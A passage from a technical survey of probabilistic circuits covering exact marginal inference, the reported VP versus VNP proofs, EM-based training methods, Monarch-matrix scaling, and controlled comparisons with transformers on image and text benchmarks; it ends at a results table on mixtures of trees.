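Probabilistic neural circuits gain expressiveness by giving up some exact queries. In an ordinary circuit, the weights at a sum node are constants. In a neural circuit, a neural network computes them from variables outside the node's scope. For the garden, such a model might be

$$P(r, s, w) = P(r) \sum_c \theta_c(r)\, p_c(s, w)$$

where $\theta_c(r)$ is the network's output. An ordinary circuit would need separate sum nodes to use different weights in different contexts, while the network can adjust the weights to fit each one.

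Summing out the sprinkler and the grass is still easy, because the weights add up to 1 whether or not it rains. Summing out rain is harder, because $r$ is now an input to the network and we can't push the sum through it. The only general method is to run the calculation once for each combination of input values, which takes two runs for one yes-or-no variable and about a billion for 30. The model therefore guarantees exact single-pass answers for only some marginal queries, depending on which variables feed the network.

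### Easy marginals without a small circuit

Even with negative weights, the parity constraints of the previous section have no small circuit unless FP = #P. In *The Limits of Tractable Marginalization*, Broadrick and colleagues start from the fact that, for binary variables, every known circuit model with fast marginals for every subset of variables computes a polynomial in which no variable has a power above 1.

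Such a polynomial makes it easy to find the probability that a given number of variables are true. Replacing both $r$ and $w$ with $t$ in the polynomial for rain and wet grass gives $0.64 + 0.175t + 0.185t^2$. The coefficient of $t$, 0.175, is the probability that exactly one of the two variables is true.

Broadrick and colleagues designed the parity constraints to make such counts hard. The constraints cover variables $x_1, \dots, x_n$, plus two more, $y_{ijk}$ and $z_{ijk}$, for every triple of indices. An odd number of $y_{ijk}, x_i, x_j, x_k$ must be 1, and exactly one of $y_{ijk}$ and $z_{ijk}$ must be 1, so each $y, z$ pair adds exactly one to the count of ones. Fixing $y_{ijk}$ at 0 imposes the rule that an odd number of $x_i, x_j, x_k$ are 1. Leaving $y_{ijk}$ free removes that rule, because $y_{ijk}$ can take whichever value is needed. Counting the solutions with $k + n^3$ ones in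 total therefore gives the number of solutions with $k$ ones to any chosen set of these three-variable rules, which is #P-hard to compute.

Ordinary marginals remain easy to compute because Gaussian elimination solves parity equations. However, the elimination uses arithmetic where $1 + 1 = 0$, and an arithmetic circuit over ordinary numbers has no evident way to simulate it.

Broadrick and colleagues also found that circuits are, in one sense, as general as possible for queries with virtual evidence, which multiplies the probabilities of some states by a factor instead of ruling them out. If a sensor's reading is four times as likely when the grass is wet, setting $w$ to 4 and the other indicators to 1 raises the probability of rain from 0.2 to about 0.37.

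Their completeness result concerns the real RAM, an idealized computer that stores exact real numbers and performs each arithmetic operation in one step. If a real RAM can answer every virtual-evidence query about a distribution in polynomial time, the distribution has a polynomial-size circuit. This is because some path through the program's comparisons must compute the right polynomial for all inputs, and the arithmetic along that path is a circuit. It is still unknown whether the same holds for ordinary computers, which work with digits.

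### What the VP versus VNP proofs change

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. OpenAI released another proof a few hours later. Both proofs have versions verified in the proof checker Lean, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

VP contains the families of polynomials that polynomial-size arithmetic circuits can compute, with subtraction allowed and the degree growing at most polynomially. VNP contains the sums of such polynomials over exponentially many settings of some of their variables:

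$$f(x) = \sum_{e \in \{0,1\}^m} g(x, e)$$

This is the same operation as summing out the variables $e$. The theorem therefore proves what was a conjecture before November, that summing variables out of a small arithmetic circuit with no structural restrictions can produce a function that has no small circuit.

The proofs concern the permanent. *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) compares their lower bounds on circuit size for an $n \times n$ matrix, which are $2^{\Omega((\log n)^{4/3})}$ in Anthropic's proof and $2^{\Omega((\log n)^{5/4})}$ in OpenAI's. Both bounds grow faster than any polynomial, but far more slowly than the size of the best known circuits, which is about $2^n$. If we set the unknown constant in the exponent to 1, the larger bound is only about 3 million for $n = 1000$, and the matrix already has a million entries.

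The permanent can be interpreted as a distribution over random seatings of $n$ people in $n$ seats, with a yes-or-no variable for each person and seat. The generating polynomial is the permanent divided by $n!$, so the distribution has no polynomial-size generating circuit. By the 2024 equivalence, it has no polynomial-size circuit of the other known kinds either, even with negative weights. A simple shuffle can still sample from it. Its marginals are #P-hard, so it is not another example of a distribution with easy marginals but no small circuit.

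The proofs remove the assumption from some statements about circuits but not from others:

| Statement | Earlier assumption | Now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summing variables out of an unrestricted small circuit can require a large one | VP ≠ VNP | proved |
| Random seating has no polynomial-size circuit, even with negative weights | VP ≠ VNP | proved |
| The parity constraints have easy marginals but no small circuit | FP ≠ #P | still conditional |
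| Generating circuits with four-valued variables have no fast algorithm for marginals | FP ≠ #P | still conditional |
| Exact inference in general has no polynomial-time algorithm | FP ≠ #P | still conditional |

The last three remain conditional because FP ≠ #P covers any computation, including inspecting individual digits and branching on them, whereas an arithmetic circuit can only add and multiply. Computational Complexity explains that VP ≠ VNP does not imply even its closest equivalent for logic circuits, which would be weaker than showing that NP problems need large logic circuits. An algebraic reduction from the permanent might make the parity result unconditional, but the published proof relies on #P-hardness.

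The new theorem doesn't settle P versus NP either. Quanta Magazine described the problem as open on 3 December 2026. Aaronson raised his confidence that P ≠ NP from 95% to 96%.

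## How well trained circuits fit images and text

The lower bounds on circuit size don't show how well circuits fit natural data, so researchers train circuits on images and text and score them on new examples. On text scored one character at a time, the best circuits match some neural models. They are well behind on text with larger vocabularies and on images. Part of the problem seems to be training, which leaves much of a large circuit's capacity unused.

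### Expectation-maximization

Training usually keeps the circuit's structure fixed and adjusts the weights and leaf distributions to make the training data as probable as possible. A widely used method, expectation-maximization (EM), estimates the hidden choice at each sum node and then updates the weights to match.

Take the two-component garden circuit, and suppose the training data consists of three mornings:

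| Morning | From component 1 | From component 2 | Flow to component 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rain, wet grass, sprinkler off | 0.1944 | 0.0070 | 0.965 |
| No rain, dry grass, sprinkler on | 0.0006 | 0.2520 | 0.002 |
| No rain, wet grass, sprinkler on | 0.0024 | 0.0630 | 0.037 |

Component 1's flow for each morning is its share of that morning's total probability. The three flows add up to 1.004, so the new weight of component 1 is 1.004/3, or about 0.33, up from 0.3. The rainy morning accounts for 0.965 of the 1.004, so component 1's new probability of rain is 0.965/1.004, or 0.96. Updating every weight and leaf this way raises the probability of the three mornings together from 0.0033 to 0.032, close to the maximum possible under any model, which is 1/27, or 0.037.

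In a deeper circuit, a node's flow is the probability that the top-down sampling walk visited it, given the observed example. Suresh, Sidheekh and colleagues (2025), in *Tractable Sharpness-Aware Learning of Probabilistic Circuits*, define the flow from a sum node $n$ to its child $c$ as

$$F_{n,c}(x) = \theta_{n,c}\, \frac{p_c(x)}{p_n(x)}\, F_n(x)$$

The root has a flow of 1, and a product node passes its whole flow to every child. One upward and one backward pass give all the flows for an example. EM then sets each weight to its edge's share of the total flow out of the sum node:

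$$\theta'_{n,c} = \frac{\sum_x F_{n,c}(x)}{\sum_{c'} \sum_x F_{n,c'}(x)}$$

### Gradients and small batches

The alternative is gradient ascent, usually with Adam, a standard optimizer for neural networks. It uses the same information, because the flow along an edge equals the edge's weight times the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to that weight.

Liu and Van den Broeck (2025), in *Rethinking Probabilistic Circuit Parameter Learning*, show that plain gradient ascent and EM differ in how they limit each step. Both maximize a linear approximation of the log-likelihood minus a penalty for moving too far. Gradient ascent penalizes the squared change in the parameters, while EM penalizes the KL divergence between the old and new distributions, with hidden variables included. EM's penalty seems a better fit for circuits, since the same change in a weight can matter far more at one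 node than at another.

Standard EM reads the whole dataset before each update, which is too slow for large datasets. The obvious shortcut is to take a small batch and move every weight part of the way towards the values that the batch suggests. But a batch may say almost nothing about some nodes. Suppose a circuit mixes two well-separated bumps, and the batch is a single example under the left one. The shortcut changes the weights beneath both bumps at the same rate. Liu and Van den Broeck instead use

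$$\theta'_{n,c} = \frac{\text{TD}(n)\,\theta_{n,c} + \alpha\, F_{n,c}}{Z}$$

where $\text{TD}(n)$ is the probability that the sampling walk visits $n$ when there is no evidence, $F_{n,c}$ is the average flow over the batch, $\alpha$ sets the step size and $Z$ makes the weights add up to 1. In the example with two bumps, this rule almost doubles the step on the left and multiplies the step on the right by about 0.0004.

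Later papers call this rule Anemone. In Liu and Van den Broeck's test on image patches, all the EM methods beat Adam, and Anemone did best. *SymCircuit* (2026) reports that Anemone converges eight times faster than Adam on sum weights. EM worked badly on SymCircuit's yes-or-no leaves, where the log-likelihood fell from −5.37 to −25.30 nats early in training (a nat is about 1.44 bits), so SymCircuit trains its leaves with Adam.

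Large circuits can also overfit, especially when data is scarce. Suresh and colleagues trace this to sharp optima, where a small change in the weights causes a large drop in likelihood. They measure sharpness by summing the log-likelihood's second derivatives with respect to each weight, and show that a circuit can compute this sum exactly in linear time. Adding a penalty based on this sum made their circuits generalize better.

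### Choosing the structure

For text, the usual structure is a hidden Markov model. For images, a common choice is a hidden Chow-Liu tree, which takes three steps to build:

1. Estimate how strongly each pair of variables depends on each other in the training data.
2. Join the variables into the tree with the greatest total dependence.
3. Put a hidden variable with $h$ states in the place of each original variable, and attach the original to it as a leaf.

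The tree determines which hidden variables interact directly, and $h$ limits how much information can pass between them. The number of edges in the circuit grows roughly as $h^2$.

Other methods alter the structure during training, for example by pruning edges that carry little flow and growing new ones. Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2025) note in *Scaling Probabilistic Circuits via Monarch Matrices* that the resulting irregular connections are hard to process in parallel on graphics processors (GPUs). A 2026 method updates the structure as data arrives, but it applies to deterministic, structured-decomposable circuits.

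### Bits per dimension and perplexity

Benchmarks measure how much probability a model gives to test examples. For an example $x$ with $D$ variables,

$$\text{bits per dimension} = -\frac{1}{D} \log_2 p(x)$$

averaged over the test set. Lower is better. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 variables, each with 256 possible values, so a model that guessed uniformly would score 8. The same measure for text is bits per character.

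Language models often process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average number of bits per token. A perplexity of 190 means that the model's average uncertainty about each token equals that of a uniform choice among 190 tokens.

### Scaling up, 2020 to 2024

Early implementations were slow because circuits have many sparse, irregular connections, while GPUs are best at large, regular operations. Peharz, Lang and colleagues (2020), in *Einsum Networks*, combined large numbers of sums and products into single operations, cutting time and memory by up to two orders of magnitude. They also showed how to compute EM updates with the automatic differentiation in neural network software. These changes made it feasible to train circuits on photographs of house numbers and faces.

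Liu, Zhang and Van den Broeck (2022), in *Scaling Up Probabilistic Circuits by Latent Variable Distillation*, found that performance soon stopped improving as circuits grew, even though a larger circuit can represent more distributions. They attributed this to the difficulty of optimizing a huge number of hidden states so that each has a good role, and they used a neural network to guide the choice of roles.

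In their text experiment, the network was BERT, a language model that turns a passage into a list of numbers representing its content. For each position in a 32-token sequence, they ran BERT on the text from there to the end, then clustered the results and treated each cluster as one hidden state. With the hidden states filled in, they found the best weights by counting, then refined them with ordinary EM on the text alone. Hidden Markov models that started from BERT's clusters kept improving as states were added, up to 1,250, the most tested, while those with random starting weights plateaued.

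The neural network supplies only a starting point, so it doesn't have to limit the circuit's performance. *Understanding the Distillation Process from Deep Generative Models to Tractable Probabilistic Circuits* (2023) gives theoretical and experimental evidence that the circuit can outperform the network.

Gala, de Campos and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Integral Circuits*, tried continuous hidden variables instead. A sum node becomes an integral, which they approximate at $N$ fixed points:

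$$\int p(z)\, p(x \mid z)\, dz \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, p(z_i)\, p(x \mid z_i)$$

The right-hand side is a sum node with $N$ children, so the result is an ordinary circuit with exact marginals. Small neural networks generate its weights during training, and nearby points tend to get similar weights. On several benchmarks, these circuits outperformed circuits whose weights were learned directly by EM or gradient ascent.

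*Scaling Tractable Probabilistic Circuits* (Liu, Ahmed and Van den Broeck, 2024) addresses the hardware problem with a software package called PyJuice. The researchers found that GPUs were spending much of their time reloading the same product-node outputs for different sum nodes. PyJuice processes sum nodes in blocks, so each output is loaded fewer times and much of the computation becomes matrix multiplication. On a hidden Markov model with 130 million edges, PyJuice took 2.9 seconds for one pass through 60,000 training examples, while two older packages took 92 and 935 seconds. The largest circuit they timed had 2 billion edges and ran on a single consumer graphics card.

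### Monarch matrices

In these large circuits, most edges connect a block of $h$ product nodes to a block of $h$ sum nodes. The weights form a dense $h \times h$ matrix, so doubling $h$ quadruples the computation. Zhang and colleagues replaced the dense matrix with a Monarch matrix, a type of sparse matrix first used to make neural networks more efficient.

The $h$ inputs form a square grid with $\sqrt{h}$ rows and columns. The first layer of sums mixes the values within each column, and the second mixes the results within each row. Every input can still affect every output, but the number of weights falls from $h^2$ to $2h^{3/2}$. With 16,384 hidden states, that is 4.2 million weights instead of 268 million.

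The idea comes from multiplying two circuits, which builds each weight matrix in the product from a matrix $A$ in one circuit and a matrix $B$ in the other. Applying $A$ and then $B$ avoids writing out the full combination. Zhang and colleagues kept these two steps but let the weights vary across the grid. Multiplying smaller trained circuits is also a way to initialize a large one. On one model with 32,768 hidden states, this initialization improved the score from 1.88 to 1.81 bits per character.

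The text benchmarks were Text8, which uses 27 distinct characters, and LM1B, a collection of about a billion words, split here using a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. The neural models listed for comparison were flow models, which turn random noise into data through a reversible function, and diffusion models, which learn to undo gradual corruption of the data.

| Model | Type | Text8, bits per character | LM1B, perplexity |
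| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NPC² (squared circuit) | circuit | 3.17 | |
| SparsePC (pruned and regrown) | circuit | 2.60 | |
| HMM, dense matrices | circuit | 1.69 | 320.78 |
| HMM, Monarch matrices | circuit | 1.57 | 190.34 |
| IAF/SCF (2019) | flow | 1.88 | |
| Argmax Coupling Flow (2021) | flow | 1.80 | |
| D3PM Uniform (2021) | diffusion | at most 1.61 | at most 137.9 |
| SEDD Uniform (2024) | diffusion | at most 1.47 | at most 40.24 |

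The diffusion scores are upper limits because those models can't compute their likelihoods exactly, so their true scores may be better. On Text8, the Monarch model beats both flow models and probably comes close to the older diffusion model. It can generate 256 characters in 0.017 seconds, compared with 3.6 seconds for D3PM. On LM1B, it is far behind SEDD, whose perplexity is lower by a factor of at least 4.7, a difference of more than 280 bits over a 128-token sequence.

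The gains on Text8 come from having more hidden states. Sparse Monarch matrices let Zhang and colleagues go from 32,768 states to 524,288. With the same number of states, dense matrices fit better but need far more arithmetic. A Monarch model with 65,536 states matches a dense one with 32,768 while using about one thirty-second of the arithmetic. Doubling the number of states generally helps less as the model grows. Going from 4,096 to 8,192 states improves the Monarch model by 0.115 bits per character, and going from 262,144 to 524,288 improves it by 0.031.

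For images, Zhang and colleagues used hidden Chow-Liu trees with up to 16,384 states. These are the bits per dimension on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, at two resolutions:

| Model | Type | ImageNet32 | ImageNet64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QPC (from integral circuits) | circuit | 5.08 | 5.05 |
| Monarch | circuit | 4.62 | 4.33 |
| RealNVP (2017) | flow | 4.28 | 3.98 |
| Glow (2018) | flow | 4.09 | 3.81 |
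| VDM (2021) | diffusion | 3.72 | 3.40 |

The Monarch circuit scores worse than the oldest neural model here. On ImageNet32, it trails VDM by 0.9 bits per dimension, or about 2,760 bits per image. Some earlier circuit papers reported fewer bits per dimension, but they used a colour conversion that discards information, so their scores aren't comparable with those of neural models. With that conversion, the Monarch circuit scores 4.01 on ImageNet32, slightly better than the 4.06 of the best circuit trained by latent variable distillation.

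Part of the gap may arise because the circuit models each 8-by-8-pixel patch of an image independently, so it can't use one patch to predict its neighbour. Zhang and colleagues suggest another reason may be that images lack a uniform structure as effective as the HMM is for text. Neither table includes a neural model newer than 2024 or a transformer that predicts text one token at a time, so circuits probably compare less favourably with current models.

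### How much dependence a circuit learns

Zilei Shao and Anji Liu studied the diminishing returns in *Latent State Utilization in Probabilistic Circuits*. They trained hidden Chow-Liu trees on 16-by-16-pixel crops of ImageNet32, keeping the tree fixed while increasing the number of hidden states from 16 to 2,048. They measured how much the model's distribution linked different parts of a crop.

Their measure was mutual information, the average number of bits that knowing one part saves in describing the other:

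$$I(X;Y) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}\right]$$

A circuit computes all three probabilities in the mutual information exactly, so estimating it only required averaging over samples. Each of the 563 ways of dividing a crop cuts the tree at one hidden variable with $h$ states. The two sides are independent given that variable, so their mutual information can't exceed $\log_2 h$ bits. Each doubling of $h$ raises this limit by one bit.

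The dependence that the circuits learned rose by only 0.23 bits each time the number of states doubled. With 2,048 states, it averaged 3.62 bits, against a ceiling of 11 bits, and no division reached half the ceiling. The dependence in the data is at least 8.37 bits. If the trend continued, the average would reach that level after about 21 more doublings, at over 4 billion states.

That last figure comes from neural networks trained to match the two parts of a crop. Given one part, the network must pick its true partner from 4,096 candidates, and its success gives a lower-bound estimate of the mutual information between the parts. This estimate can't exceed 12 bits, so the true value may be higher.

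These numbers point to a learning problem as well as a capacity problem. A hidden variable with 2,048 states has room for 8.37 bits, and the trained circuit uses less than half of that. But a circuit with this tree may not be able to reach 8.37 bits, because each side of the crop would have to determine the hidden state on its own, and the same hidden variables have to serve many divisions at once. Capacity is also a limit for some divisions, where the estimated dependence exceeds 11 bits. The experiment doesn't completely separate the two causes.

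Shao and Liu also prove that training can fail entirely from a bad starting point. Suppose both components of the garden circuit begin with equal weights and identical leaves. Each morning's flow then splits equally between the components, so both receive the same update and remain identical. The circuit treats rain and wet grass as independent, however long training lasts. The same happens with any number of hidden states, and with gradient methods as well as EM. In practice, random starting weights or rounding errors make the states differ, but they still have to develop different roles.

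During training of a circuit with 256 states, most images became strongly associated with a few states in less than one pass through the data. These associations took longer to settle. Only 23% of images were most strongly associated with the same state at update 400 as at update 50, and 48% had the same strongest association at updates 400 and 800.

This suggested a way to choose a starting point with little computation. Shao and Liu train several candidates for two passes, discard those that send most images to the same few states, and keep the one in which images are most strongly associated with particular states. They choose among trees in a similar way before training begins. Together, the two choices improved the log-likelihood by 8.7 to 11.6 nats per crop compared with equal starting weights on the original tree.

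For a circuit with 1,024 states, the gain of 11.6 nats is almost as large as the 12.7 nats gained by doubling the number of states from 512, but it is still small, at about 0.02 bits per dimension. Random noise also beat latent variable distillation at five of the seven sizes tested, so a neural teacher may matter less with newer training methods.

In a separate test on full ImageNet32 images, choosing a better tree and starting point improved the score from 4.648 to 4.637. That closed about 1% of the gap to VDM's 3.72. Either much better training methods remain to be found, or most of the gap comes from the structure of these circuits.

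Sidheekh and Natarajan (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Probabilistic Circuits via Voronoi Tessellations*, attribute more of the problem to structure, arguing that fixed sum weights prevent a circuit from adapting to different regions of the data. Their circuits divide the input space into cells and use a different component in each. In general this makes exact marginals intractable, because a slanted boundary depends jointly on variables that the product nodes need to separate. They recover exact inference by making the cells follow the circuit's splits, and otherwise compute guaranteed upper and lower bounds.

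### What a likelihood score can miss

The score of 4.637 is better than the 5.085 of the best published circuit in Shao and Liu's comparison. But the published circuits model the whole image, while Shao and Liu's model divides it into four quadrants and treats them as independent. Given the left half of a photograph, their model would compute the exact probability of any right half, but the answer would be the same whatever the left half contained. A model can therefore score better on the benchmark and still be useless for predicting one quadrant from another.

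The test examples come from the same source as the training data, so a good score doesn't show that a model can predict the effects of actions, such as turning on a sprinkler.

Average scores also hide errors about rare events. In the earlier example of a warning sign that appears once in a thousand cases, one model put the chance of harm given the sign at 0.1% when the true chance was 30%. That error would worsen the model's average score by only about 0.002 bits per case. Spread over the 3,072 variables of a small image, it would be far too small to show up in any of the scores above. To find it, an evaluator would have to collect cases in which the sign appeared and check the conditional probability directly.

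## Controlled comparisons between circuits and transformers

The benchmark scores in the previous section come from models that differ in almost every respect, so they don't show why circuits do worse on text. In *The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits*, published in May 2026, Zhao and colleagues looked for the cause by changing one part of a model at a time. They conclude that circuits have trouble making confident predictions because a circuit can only average a fixed set of distributions. Circuits also combine words in a fixed pattern, which suits some sentences better than others. Both problems have repairs, but the more successful one appears to give up exact marginals.

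### Two ways to predict the next token

A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, reads the tokens so far, $x_{\le t}$, and computes a vector $h_t$ of $d$ numbers. Each token $v$ in the vocabulary has its own vector $w_v$, and the product $w_v \cdot h_t$ is the token's score, or logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p(v \mid x_{\le t}) = \frac{\exp(w_v \cdot h_t)}{\sum_u \exp(w_u \cdot h_t)}$$

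A circuit represents whole sequences, but it can make the same kind of prediction. Setting the leaves for all later tokens to 1 sums them out, and a ratio of two marginals gives the distribution of the next token. Every term in the circuit's polynomial contains exactly one leaf for that token, so the ratio is a weighted average of leaf distributions:

$$p(v \mid x_{\le t}) = \sum_{i=1}^{r} c_i(x_{\le t})\, B_i(v)$$

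The weights $c_i$ depend on the context, but the distributions $B_i$ do not. In a hidden Markov model (HMM), $c_i$ is the probability that the next hidden state is $i$, and $B_i$ is that state's distribution over tokens.

Both models can therefore train on the same task. The loss below is the average of $-\ln p$ for the correct next token, in nats, so lower is better.

### Averages of fixed distributions

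Suppose the vocabulary is "sun", "rain" and "snow", and an HMM has two hidden states:

| State | Sun | Rain | Snow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Every average of these rows gives snow a probability of 0.1, even if the text so far is about skiing, and the probability of sun can never exceed 0.8. A logit model with two numbers in its vector can produce every distribution in which all three words are possible. Let the logits for sun, rain and snow be $h_1$, $h_2$ and 0. Setting both $h_1$ and $h_2$ to −5 then gives snow a probability of 0.987.

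A third hidden state would fix the HMM here, but a realistic vocabulary would need many more. An average of the $B_i$ can give a token more than 50% only if at least one $B_i$ does, and each $B_i$ can do so for only one token. An HMM with 128 states can therefore give more than 50% to at most 128 different tokens across all contexts, while the vocabulary in Zhao and colleagues' main test has 50,257.

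Logits have a limit too. The matrix of log-probabilities for every token in every context has rank at most $d + 1$, which can keep a model from matching the true distribution. But *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) explains that this limit doesn't constrain the probabilities a model can give to its top choice.

To measure how much the output matters, Zhao and colleagues combined two ways of reading the context with two ways of making the prediction:

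| Context | Averages fixed distributions | Uses logits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden Markov model | HMM | Logit-HMM |
| Transformer | Prob-Transformer | Transformer |

The Logit-HMM treats the HMM's hidden-state probabilities as a feature vector and computes logits from it. The Prob-Transformer encodes the context as a transformer does, but converts $h_t$ into positive weights that sum to 1 and uses them to average $d$ learned distributions.

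They trained all four on Penn Treebank (newspaper text) and part of WikiText-103 (Wikipedia articles), with $d$ ranging from 8 to 128. The logit output substantially narrowed the gap between circuits and transformers but didn't eliminate it.

The comparison is slightly uneven. A plain HMM has about half as many parameters as the other models at the same $d$, because it needs only one table the size of the vocabulary. The HMM with 128 states has 6.45 million parameters, so it is most fairly compared with the Logit-HMM with 64 states, which has 6.49 million. Zhao and colleagues also trained the HMMs with AdamW, a variant of Adam, although the expectation-maximization methods of the previous section fit circuits better than Adam in other tests.

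All the models are tiny by current standards. The transformers have two layers and at most 13.3 million parameters, and the Penn Treebank training set has about 1.1 million tokens. A bottleneck from too few states should matter less in a large circuit. The largest Monarch HMM in the previous section had 524,288 states for the 27 characters of Text8, which gave it plenty of distributions to average, so its remaining gap on Text8 probably has another cause.

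### Whether a logit output keeps exact marginals

A world model has to support queries about any of its variables, given any others. The Logit-HMM still defines a valid distribution over sequences and can predict the next token from all the earlier ones, but inference becomes difficult when an earlier token is missing.

Suppose a missing token is equally likely to be either of two words. The logit for rain is 4 after one word and 0 after the other, and the only alternative to rain always has a logit of 0. The two predictions for rain are then 0.982 and 0.5, and the correct answer is their average, 0.74. A single pass that averaged the logits first would give 0.88. In an ordinary circuit, sums can be moved past other sums and past products with separate scopes, but they can't be moved past the exponential and division in a softmax. The general method for a transformer is to run it once for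 every possible way to fill the gaps, which means about 2.5 billion runs for two missing tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257.

Other autoregressive models, which predict one variable at a time, have the same problem. *Training and Inference on Any-Order Autoregressive Models the Right Way* (2022) notes that they can't compute arbitrary marginals efficiently in general. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) reports that conditioning them exactly is #P-hard even for simple constraints on how a sequence of fixed length ends, except in first-order Markov models, where each token depends only on the one before it.

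These results are about autoregressive models in general, so they don't prove that the Logit-HMM is hard. But the proof that circuits are exact no longer applies to it, so I'd need another proof before calling its marginals exact.

Storing each $B_i$ as a set of logits would keep the marginals exact, but it wouldn't help with confident predictions, because the circuit would still average the resulting distributions.

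A hybrid can keep part of the guarantee. *Breaking the Factorization Barrier in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) multiplies a circuit's distribution by separate neural weights for each token position. In the weather example, suppose the circuit's average is 0.45 for sun, 0.45 for rain and 0.1 for snow, and a network weights them by 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98. Rescaling gives snow a probability of 0.92, which no average of the two states could reach. Because the weights only multiply leaves, one pass can still sum out any of the tokens being generated. However, the network computes the weights from its input text, and summing over that text would again require running the network on every possibility.

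### What can pass through a tree

The gap that remains after changing the output concerns context. Zhao and colleagues analyse it with separation rank, which measures how closely a function can tie two groups of variables together. For groups $A$ and $B$, it is the smallest $R$ for which

$$f(x_A, x_B) = \sum_{i=1}^{R} g_i(x_A)\, h_i(x_B)$$

A rank of 1 means the groups are independent. If $B$ is a single token that always copies a token in $A$, and there are 512 possible tokens, the rank is 512 because each value needs its own term. For 16 copied tokens, the rank is $512^{16}$, or about $2 \times 10^{43}$.

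In a structured-decomposable circuit, all products split the variables according to one tree, the vtree. Let $d$ be the largest number of different functions that any subtree passes up to the rest of the circuit. If $A$ is exactly the set of variables in one subtree, the rank is at most $d$, because only those functions link $A$ to the other variables. But if the tree joins the variables in pairs at the bottom and $A$ contains one variable from each pair, each pair can contribute a factor of $d$, so with $T$ variables the rank can reach $d^{T/2}$.

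Zhao and colleagues' Theorem 1 states that every such circuit has a split, aligned with its tree, for which

$$\log \text{sep}(f; A, B) = \tilde{O}(T \log d)$$

where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. Earlier work gives $\tilde{O}(d \log d)$ for a transformer whose vector has length $d$ and whose depth is below $\log_3 d$. Since $T$ and $d$ are often of similar size, they consider the two comparable. Their proof establishes only an upper bound on the circuit's rank, which doesn't by itself show that a circuit can get that high. The example with pairs does, for a suitable tree and suitable weights.

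A circuit can link many pairs of tokens strongly if the two tokens in each pair are joined low in the tree. Zhao and colleagues tested this with two kinds of random sequences, one in which each token repeats immediately (a a b b) and one in which the second half repeats the first (a b a b). They built one tree that pairs neighbours and another that pairs each token in the first half with its copy in the second. The transformer had five layers and about 4.1 million parameters.

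| Data | Tree pairing neighbours | Tree pairing distant copies | Transformer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate repeats | 3.158 | 6.283 | 3.018 |
| Repeated first half | 6.297 | 3.144 | 3.018 |

With the right tree, a circuit comes close to the transformer. With the wrong one, it learns essentially nothing. The transformer's parameter count and losses both fit a vocabulary of about 512 tokens, for which uniform guessing would give a loss of 6.24. A perfect predictor of a 32-token sequence would get 16 tokens free and guess the other 15 after the first, for an average of 3.02, which is the transformer's score. (Zhao and colleagues describe scoring only the second half of the a b a b sequences, but a perfect predictor's loss would then be 0, so the reported numbers seem to cover whole sequences.)

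The mismatch in this test is as bad as possible because, in both failing cases, the tree puts every token and its copy on opposite sides of the root. Even with 512 states, the root can pass on at most 6.2 nats, or one token's worth, while copying all 16 tokens takes about 100 nats. A tree that separated only some of the tokens from their copies would do better.

### Routing that depends on the input

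A transformer doesn't have to commit to a tree. Its attention mechanism decides, for each input, which earlier tokens to draw information from. To see how much this matters, Zhao and colleagues restricted the attention of some transformers to a fixed tree and trained them on a mixture of the two copying patterns. They also compared the same three designs on Penn Treebank:

| Attention | Copying patterns | Penn Treebank |
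| --- | --- | --- |
| Unrestricted | 3.077 ± 0.057 | 3.818 ± 0.008 |
| Fixed tree, neighbours | 3.312 ± 0.461 | 3.827 ± 0.007 |
| Fixed tree, distant copies | 3.154 ± 0.016 | 3.871 ± 0.006 |

They take this as evidence that fixed routing hurts any type of model, though the effect looks small. On Penn Treebank, the tree for neighbours loses only 0.009 nats, about the size of the reported variation, and the other tree loses 0.053. On the copying patterns, the result for the tree for neighbours varies too much to draw a conclusion. These losses are all far smaller than the 3 nats the circuits lost with a mismatched tree, so fixed routing alone doesn't explain the circuits' failure. The narrow connection between subtrees probably matters at least as much.

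Researchers have tried to give circuits input-dependent routing, but the resulting models usually lose some exact queries. For example, *Probabilistic Neural Circuits* (Zuidberg Dos Martires, 2024) orders the variables of the neural circuit described earlier and proves that marginals are fast if they sum out later variables and keep earlier ones. Such a model can predict tomorrow's weather from today's, but has no general efficient method for inferring today's from tomorrow's. Sidheekh and Natarajan describe similar restrictions in two older designs. Conditional sum-product networks can't efficiently sum over the features that set their weights, and sum-product-quotient networks allow only marginals that agree with a particular variable order.

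Sidheekh and Natarajan built circuits that use different components in different regions of the data and compared them with an ordinary circuit on a six-variable dataset of electricity measurements. The ordinary circuit had an average log-likelihood of 0.56, as did the version that stays exact because its regions follow the circuit's splits. The version with unrestricted regions scored at least 1.73, but it can only bound its marginals. Sidheekh and Natarajan note that the exact version's routing makes it deterministic, which may cancel out what it gains from adapting to the data.

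### Mixtures of trees

Another option is to combine several circuits, each with its own tree, under one sum node. The result is still smooth and decomposable, so one pass gives exact marginals. But it is no longer structured-decomposable, so queries that multiply two circuits, such as conditioning on a logical formula, may become hard.

Zhao and colleagues' Theorem 2 shows that a mixture of circuits with different trees can compactly represent a function that no small circuit with a single tree can. Suppose that $A(y)$ has a small circuit with one tree and $B(y)$ has a small circuit with another, but no single tree gives both a small circuit. Let $F$ equal $A(y)$ when a binary switch variable is on and $B(y)$ when it is off. A sum node over the two circuits represents $F$ compactly. No small circuit with a single tree can represent $F$, because fixing the switch on or off would give small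 circuits for both $A$ and $B$ with that same tree.

They then compared the best single tree with two kinds of mixture. For one, they trained each tree separately on data that suited it and then combined the trees. For the other, they trained the whole mixture from scratch. They used the copying patterns, Penn Treebank, and UD-ATIS, a small collection of sentences about air travel.

| Data | Best single tree | Trees trained separately first | Mixture trained from scratch |
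| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copying patterns | 6.219 | 5.431 | 6.117 |
| UD-ATIS | 6.975 | 6.779 | 6.755 |
| Penn Treebank | 6.527 | 6.527 | 6.531 |

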